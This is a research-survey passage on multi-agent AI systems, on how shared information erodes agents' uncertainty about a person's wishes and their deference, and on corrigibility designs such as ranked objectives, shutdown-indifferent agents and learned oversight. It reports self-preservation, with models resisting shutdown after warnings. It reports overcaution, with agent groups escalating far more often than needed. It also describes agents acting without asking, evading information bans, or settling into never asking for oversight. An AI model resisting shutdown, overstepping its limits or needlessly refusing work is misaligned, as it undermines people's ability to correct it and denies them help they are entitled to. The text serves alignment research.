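Whether agents keep their uncertainty also depends on what they put in their messages. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested this with language models and found the effect that the dice and storage-unit examples predict. In one task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. Their combined forecast was right in 44 of 60 cases when they exchanged only their probabilities that the order and product matched, and in all 60 when they passed on the specifications. Two of the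 three models had stated exactly the right probabilities, so the messages had left out information the forecast needed.

Chu and Shen also calculate how much a message format leaves out:

reporting loss = H(Y | reports) − H(Y | all evidence)

Here Y is the outcome, and H is the entropy remaining in Y given either the agents' exact probabilities or everything they know. The loss is zero when the agents' observations are independent given the outcome and any information they share. In nine versions of a task with noisy sensors, the loss predicted how much worse a 27-billion-parameter model would do, to within 0.02 in the same units. A designer could therefore work out in advance how much doubt a message format would preserve, at least when the structure of the evidence is known.

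Some information is lost by accident, and doubt that survives only because agents communicate badly will disappear as they improve. In another task, one agent held a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and the other knew which entry they needed. When messages were short, the answer was right 74 times in 100 if the first agent sent entries without knowing the question, and every time if the second agent asked first. Writing the entries more compactly removed the need to ask. With 1,024 entries, a model that had received the whole manual answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, but it got all 25 right when it had more room to reason.

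A message can also remove doubt that the receiver should have had. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent hands another a finished decision, such as a search query or a command, without the uncertainty behind it. A near tie between two options can produce the same command as a confident choice. The receiver then can't see the possible harm, as when the money assistant sent only its best estimate. In the paper's tests, adding a signal of the first agent's uncertainty made the second agent less overconfident for every model tested.

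A single number would not fully solve this. *LProp* (2026) points out that a score doesn't convey the alternatives an agent would need to revise a decision later. If an agent is "75% sure", the remaining 25% could be a loss of 8, as with the furniture, or a loss of 1. If the woman never errs, asking her is worth 2 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the number reaches the next agent but is no longer tied to a particular claim.

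### When discussion improves answers

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) compared discussions that included people with discussions between language models only. Participants answered medical questions, discussed them, and answered again. People stated their confidence, while a model's confidence was measured by how consistently it answered when asked the same question five or ten times.

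| Group | Whose accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of leading 2025 models | the better model | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Pairs of leading 2025 models | the worse model | 71.9% | 78.0% |
| Three of these models | majority vote | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Three medical students | average student | 75.4% | 85.2% |
| A student and GPT-4 Turbo | the better partner | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| A student and GPT-4 Turbo | the worse partner | 52.6% | 81.5% |

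Sheffer and colleagues attribute the difference to whether one partner tends to be right when the other is unsure. They calculate how much accuracy the better partner could gain by adopting the other's answer only at confidence levels where the other is more accurate. The gain was zero for pairs of models, because the weaker model was not more accurate at any level. It was eight percentage points for a student paired with a model. In that pairing, when the better partner was least confident, it was right 24.5% of the time, while the other partner was right 67% of the time.

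The model was usually more accurate than the person it talked to, but the conversation still raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 83.0%. This fits the case for deference, and other models were poor substitutes for a person here.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The groups answered different questions, and the students who worked with a model chose which ones to discuss. Across all 56 groups, the calculated potential explained only about 9% of the variation in how much discussion helped.

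Models can also gain from talking to each other. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), discussion raised the average score of groups of three agents on a logic task from 0.72 to 0.79, and groups of five did about equally well. The effect seems to depend heavily on the task. Elahi and colleagues found that debate improved results on college-level exam questions by 4.4 points but reduced them by 3 to 8 points on four more ambiguous tasks. Two of these involved judging from a text whether its author was for or against something, which is the closest any of these tasks comes to inferring what a person wants.

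### Whether agents ask people less after talking

No published experiment appears to measure how often language-model agents defer to a person, or how unsure they are about her preferences, before and after the agents communicate with each other. Vaid's agents could report a faulty test instead of cheating, but they had little reason to doubt what people wanted.

The closest result suggests that discussion between agents leads to more deference. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) contains 2,400 test cases built from accident reports and emergency records. In each case, an agent receives a request from a supervisor or colleague and must comply, refuse, or *escalate* (pass the decision to a higher authority or a formal review). Averaged over eight models, a single agent escalated 3.8% of the cases it should have decided by itself. When three specialist agents discussed the request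 and a fourth made the decision, this rose to 28.3%, and the share of correct decisions fell from 59.1% to 55.5%.

But the specialists' job was to look for reasons not to comply. One checked for broken rules, another for hidden harm and the third for whether the decision needed oversight. Specialists whose job was to save time might have lowered the rate of unnecessary escalation instead. The rate was already 15.7% when a single specialist considered all three questions and advised the final agent, so roughly half of the increase came without any discussion among specialists. The effect also varied widely between models. The rate rose from 7% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama 3.2 3B never escalated unnecessarily in any set-up.

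Other studies measure parts of the problem in single agents. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) has models make a prediction, for example about a loan application, and then either act on it or hand the case to a person. The models differed in how sure they had to be before they acted. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences don't settle what to do, so they may take actions that the user never authorised. *AcCoRD* (2026) uses a prompt that requires an agent to check at every step for unresolved doubt about the user's preferences and to ask the user if it finds any.

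Researchers could combine these methods to directly test the effect of sharing. The simulated users in Qiu and colleagues' flight-booking task have known preferences, so researchers can calculate the correct belief at every stage. Several assistants could each see part of one user's history and decide whether to book a flight, leave it unbooked or ask the user. They would then exchange records, probabilities or recommendations and decide again. A solo run, as in Fadel and colleagues' design, would show how much of any change came from facing the same decision twice.

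## Designs that keep uncertainty on purpose

Sharing information usually gives agents less reason to ask the person what they want, so a designer may try to build in uncertainty that other agents can't remove. The agents could give evidence less weight than it deserves, learn less, treat the person's wishes as changing, or use several priors at once. Other designs don't use value uncertainty and give the agent a different reason to wait or accept shutdown.

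### Overstating the noise

Suppose a designer tells the agents that each observation of U has noise variance κs², when the true figure is s². The earlier condition for waiting after pooling n observations becomes

n|x̄| ≤ κs² / (2β)

The inflation factor κ therefore only multiplies the number of observations needed to end deference. With the earlier numbers (s² = 1, β = 0.5 and an average observation of 0.4), the agents defer for only 250 observations even when κ = 100. A group that makes a hundred observations a day would reach that number on the third day.

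Wängberg and colleagues consider the Gaussian belief and the error pattern behind this formula unrealistic in most cases, but the result doesn't depend on either. An agent can discount any evidence by raising its likelihood ratio to the power 1/κ. If κ is 2, the two reports about the woman's furniture multiply the odds by 6 instead of 36, and it takes four such reports to multiply them by 36.

One agent without the inflation can undo it for the others. Suppose two agents have each made three observations averaging 0.4, and only the first uses κ = 4. If they exchange observations, the first agent's mean times its precision is 6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.6, which is below its threshold of 1, so it waits. If the second agent sends its belief instead, that belief contributes 1.2 and the first agent's own observations contribute 0.3. The total is 1.5, so the first agent acts. To prevent this, the first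 agent would have to discount incoming beliefs, and it would need to know whether the sender had already discounted them.

Pooling observations can also reveal that the assumed noise variance is inflated. Ten observations with a true noise variance of 1 will typically have a sample variance of about 1. A sample variance that small would occur only about 1% of the time if the true noise variance were 4. An agent that can revise its noise estimate will soon correct the inflated value, so the designer has to make that value permanent.

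Deliberate uncertainty makes an agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how values vary among customers, and the robot receives one noisy estimate from its own customer. Raising the robot's variance above that of the correct posterior gave it more incentive to wait but lowered the average payoff, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that has no idea what its customer wants can't tell which action to propose.

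Inflation is justified if the agents' errors are correlated. With correlation ρ, the correct factor for n observations is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. At ρ = 0.5, κ = 4 is correct for seven observations, too large for fewer, and too small for more.

### Limiting what agents learn

A designer could instead keep agents from reading certain records or talking to each other. An agent that maximises expected utility would not choose such a limit for itself, by a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If X is free information and Uₐ is the payoff of action a, then

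E[max E[Uₐ | X]] ≥ max E[Uₐ]

where each maximum is over the available actions. The agent can always ignore X and do what it would have done anyway, so learning X can't lower its expected payoff. It raises the payoff if some possible value of X would lead the agent to a better choice.

In the storage unit example, the money assistant expects 2.5 from asking a woman who errs one time in ten, and 2.75 from following the calendar assistant's advice. A ban on consulting the calendar assistant therefore lowers its expected value by 0.25, and it would accept any smaller loss to get around the ban. If the woman never erred, it would expect 3 from asking her with or without the advice, so it would have no reason to evade the ban.

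The designer therefore has to enforce the limit from outside, for example through a system that controls which combinations of records each assistant can open. The system could also let assistants report to the woman but not to each other. This keeps the decision with her, but she has to read the reports.

Good's theorem assumes that information doesn't change what anyone else does, but in games it often does. If the woman would exaggerate her dislike of her flatmate's armchair once she knew his assistant would hear about it, her own assistant could gain by committing not to share what she says. More information can also lower the payoff if a person fails to adjust to how the agent uses it, as in the games of Garber and colleagues. Agents may therefore willingly accept some limits, but only those they expect to improve the outcome. A limit meant to keep them less certain than they could be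 usually won't improve it.

### Values that change

If a person's wishes change, old evidence becomes less reliable and some uncertainty returns by itself. Suppose U changes in each step by a random amount with mean 0 and variance q, after which the agents pool n new observations with independent errors. Let v be the variance of their belief just after an update. The change raises it to v + q, and the next observations must bring it back to v if it is to remain steady:

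1/v = 1/(v + q) + n/s²

Multiplying out gives v² + qv = qs²/n, so

v = (−q + √(q² + 4qs²/n)) / 2

With q = 0.01 and s² = 1, the agents' uncertainty settles at these levels:

| Observations per step | Variance after observing | Variance just before observing again | Δ after observing if μ = 0.1 and the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
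| 100 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | below 0.001 |

Time alone no longer removes the uncertainty, but adding agents still reduces it. If β is 0.5, the agents wait when their mean is within v of zero, so going from one observation per step to a hundred shrinks that range to about a fifteenth of its size. Sharing can reduce all of the uncertainty except q, the change since anyone last observed the person.

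That part grows if nobody observes her for a while. After 50 steps without observations, the variance of the group with a hundred observations per step would rise from 0.006 to 0.506. With a mean of 0.4, these agents would have acted alone before the gap and would ask her after it. Sharing makes such gaps rarer, because some assistant has usually seen her recently, but it can also hide them. If the woman's remarks about her furniture are two years old and an imported summary omits their date, the receiving assistant can't add the uncertainty that has built up since.

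Shared errors also limit how much a group can learn. If the observations in each step have an error correlation of 0.5, and the shared error is new at each step, they never provide more information than two independent observations would, so the variance can't fall below 0.066.

A designer might tell the agents that her values change faster than they actually do. If q is set ten times too high, the variance after observing rises from 0.095 to 0.270 with one observation per step, but only from 0.006 to 0.009 with a hundred. The agents would also forget lasting preferences too quickly. If her values change at the assumed rate, the uncertainty is correct and doesn't make the agents less useful, but many of her preferences may hardly change. The model also lets U drift further and further from zero, so the agents would ask about any one action less and less often.

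### Several priors at once

An agent can use a set of priors when it has no good reason to choose one. It updates each prior by Bayes' rule and keeps all the resulting posteriors. If U has prior variance 1 and its prior mean could be anything from −1 to 1, the range of prior means has width 2. With s² = 1, the range of posterior means has width 1 after one observation and 0.18 after ten, so pooling observations narrows the set.

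Some sets of priors never narrow. Suppose the money assistant's set includes every probability strictly between 0 and 1 that the woman wants her furniture gone. However strong the evidence, some priors in the set are extreme enough to offset it, so the set is the same after updating. Other agents therefore can't remove the assistant's uncertainty by sharing information, but the assistant also can't learn anything about the question.

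Evidence can also widen a set, an effect that Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied in 1993 under the name *dilation*. In the earlier example, the flat assistant knows that the woman answered yes, but not whether the question was "Do you want to keep these?" or "Shall we get rid of these?" Suppose it has no idea of the probability p that the second wording was used. Before reading the answer, it gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that she wanted the contents gone. After a yes, this probability is p, and after a no it is 1 − p. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens the assistant's probability from exactly 1/2 to that whole range. If the calendar assistant then supplies the question, the flat assistant knows for certain whether she wanted the contents gone.

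Whether such an agent defers depends on its decision rule. Take the set of prior means from −1 to 1 again, with β = 0.5 and observations averaging 0.4:

| Decision rule | Observations before the agent acts without asking |
|---|---|
| Act as soon as one prior recommends it | 1 |
| Use only the prior with mean 0 | 3 |
| Choose the option with the best worst case | 6 |
| Wait as long as one prior recommends it | 6 |

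For prior means from −M to M, the most cautious rule in the table has the agent wait while

n|x̄| ≤ s²/(2β) + Ms²/σ₀²

where σ₀² is the variance of each prior. The set adds a constant to the limit, so enough shared observations will still exceed it.

Choosing the option with the best worst case, known as *maximin*, can make an agent cautious without making it defer. If the prior means ranged from −2 to 2, a maximin agent without observations would switch itself off, because under its most pessimistic prior the person's mistakes make even waiting too risky. The flat assistant has a similar problem. Before it reads the recorded answer, it would ask the woman, who is right nine times in ten, and expect 0.4. After it reads the answer, its worst case is that she wanted to keep everything. Asking her is then worth −0.1, so it leaves the unit alone instead. Because this happens after either answer,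 the assistant would give up as much as 0.4 to avoid reading the record. Good's theorem therefore fails for such an agent, which might choose to limit its own learning.

Agents can share the set of beliefs each considers possible instead of sharing data. If they combine these sets by keeping every belief that appears in any of them, a confident newcomer can't remove the others' doubt. One confident agent can remove it, however, if they keep only the beliefs that appear in every set.

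The person may also be unable to compare two options. Benavoli et al. model someone who can't rank options whose values differ by less than a fixed margin. Agents that have shared a lot of evidence mostly ask about close decisions, and the person may have no clear answer to those.

### Ranked objectives

Agents can also have reasons to defer that don't depend on value uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, gives an agent five objectives and has it maximise their weighted sum:

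α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

- U₁ is 1 if the agent waits for the person, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
- U₂ is negative if the agent changes the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- U₃ is 1 if all the agent's messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ penalises effects on a range of other measures, to discourage irreversible actions.
- U₅ is the payoff from the task, which lies between −B and B.

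The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with large enough gaps that the task can't outweigh the safety objectives. Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 120, 100, 70, 60 and 1. Waiting instead of acting adds 240 through U₁, while acting could add at most 220 through U₃, U₄ and U₅ (140 + 60 + 20). Nayebi proves that, in a single round with suitable gaps, the agent always waits, whatever it has observed.

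The agent's beliefs about the person's wishes affect only U₅, so reports from a thousand colleagues could change its total by at most 20. But the agent waits for the person's answer even when that answer gives it no information, and she has to approve every action. A corrigible agent can still do harm. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the person stops the agent whenever she expects the action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average.

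The proof also covers objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly, but the requirements are strict. If the smallest penalty in U₄ is 0.5, the bound for the weights above is

P(failure) ≤ (e₁ + 4e₂) / 6

where e₁ is the shortfall from imperfect planning and e₂ is the largest error in the learned total. Even with perfect planning, the designer can guarantee a failure rate below 1% only if the error stays below 0.015 in every possible situation, on a scale from −360 to 200. Merging or distilling the learned objectives could easily introduce larger errors, so exchanging models could weaken this design even though exchanging evidence doesn't.

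The multi-round version of the theorem requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent might gain later. Given the order of the weights, this is possible only if the agent values each round less than an eleventh as much as the one before, so the theorem does not apply to agents that plan far ahead.

An agent with this design must pass its objectives on to any agents it creates, but other agents need not share them. If only the money assistant had this design, it would report truthfully, and the calendar assistant could still use those reports to clear the storage unit without asking. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine whether an agent will ever violate these rules for every agent that has been tampered with. Checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

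### Having no preference about when shutdown happens

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent has preferences only between possible lives that last equally long before shutdown. It chooses at random between lives of different lengths, which is how Thornley defines having no preference, and it still does so if one of them is made better or worse.

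In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown, and finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases. Thornley proves that such an agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different lengths, so it won't resist shutdown when resisting means giving something up. The proof assumes that the agent won't give anything up to influence a lottery between outcomes if it has no preference between them, and that both choices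 leave every length possible.

One objection is that people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it instead.

The agent in this example wants only paperclips but still accepts shutdown. Becoming certain of its goal wouldn't make it resist, so the argument from full updating doesn't apply. But the guarantee covers only shutdown and doesn't require an agent to ask before it acts. Once the money assistant was sure enough about the furniture, it would clear the unit without waiting for the woman, and she could stop it only if she noticed in time.

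Sharing can interfere with training an agent to choose at random between lengths. The training reward falls when the agent repeats a length it has already chosen, so the agent must not see its earlier choices. If it could see them in a shared log, it could alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random. Distillation could also remove the randomness, because a student that memorises one sampled answer per question will choose the same length each time it gets that question, which counts as a preference under Thornley's definition.

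Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in this way. Qwen chose the longer life with an average probability of 99.5% before training and 48.7% afterwards. In another test, the models could accept a lower score for each length of life in return for a better chance of a late shutdown, a choice the training hadn't included. Training reduced the average probability of accepting from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Accepting was the more likely answer on more than half the questions before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards. This is encouraging for models that always give their most likely answer, but a model that sampled its answers would still accept a lower score to delay shutdown in a quarter to a third of cases.

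Thorstad mainly objects that the agent loses too much. If it can collect one coin in a short life or press a button that gives it time to reach more coins, it will choose each length half the time, no matter how many coins the longer life offers, so the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained in simple grid worlds were 11% to 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones. But their measure compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose, so it leaves out the loss from choosing the shorter life.

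Thorstad also doubts that resistance to shutdown is common enough to justify the drawbacks. In an experiment he reviews, three of 13 models usually kept working after a warning that the next step would shut them down. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. None of these tests involved serious harm, so they provide little evidence about how an agent with a strong reason to resist would behave.

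### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) leave the original agent unchanged and add a second system that learns when to ask a person. At each step, the original agent proposes an action. The added system then chooses to *play* or *ask*, and at the same time the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The proposed action goes ahead unless the system asks and the person oversees, in which case she can replace the action or shut the agent down.

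The main theorem applies to *potential games*, in which one function tracks every player's gains from changing only their own behaviour. If the person also gets no separate benefit from being asked, then whenever the system gains by switching from asking to playing at some point, she is left no worse off. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. The theorem is then obvious, since any change that benefits one player benefits the other equally.

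Overman and Bayati tested this in two experiments without human participants. The first used a grid world where the original agent's route crossed lava that hadn't been there during its training. The simulated person could only substitute a random safe move. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching the lava, and the players intervened in 28% of steps instead of about half. In the second experiment, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the system and the person on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The system asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

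The system weighs risk against effort and doesn't need to be unsure what the person wants. In the grid world, an unsafe action carried a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing carried penalties of 0.1 each. Considering only the current step, oversight is worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4%. If a designer fixes in advance which actions count as unsafe, other agents' opinions about the person's wishes can't change whether oversight is worthwhile. If the system has to estimate the danger, their reports could lower its estimate below 0.4%, and it would stop asking, as in the off-switch game.

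A more serious problem is that always playing and always trusting is also an equilibrium, even in front of lava. If the person always trusts, asking lowers the system's payoff and changes nothing, and overseeing is just as pointless if the system always plays. A larger penalty for unsafe actions doesn't help, because neither player can prevent one alone. Overman and Bayati prove that some safe combination of policies requires the least oversight, and that neither player gains by switching from it to another safe policy. Learning found this combination in their experiments, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. A system that learned from other agents' records that the person nearly always trusts could settle on never asking.

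Overman and Bayati expect their guarantee to extend to groups where all the agents and people play one potential game, but they leave the proof to future work.
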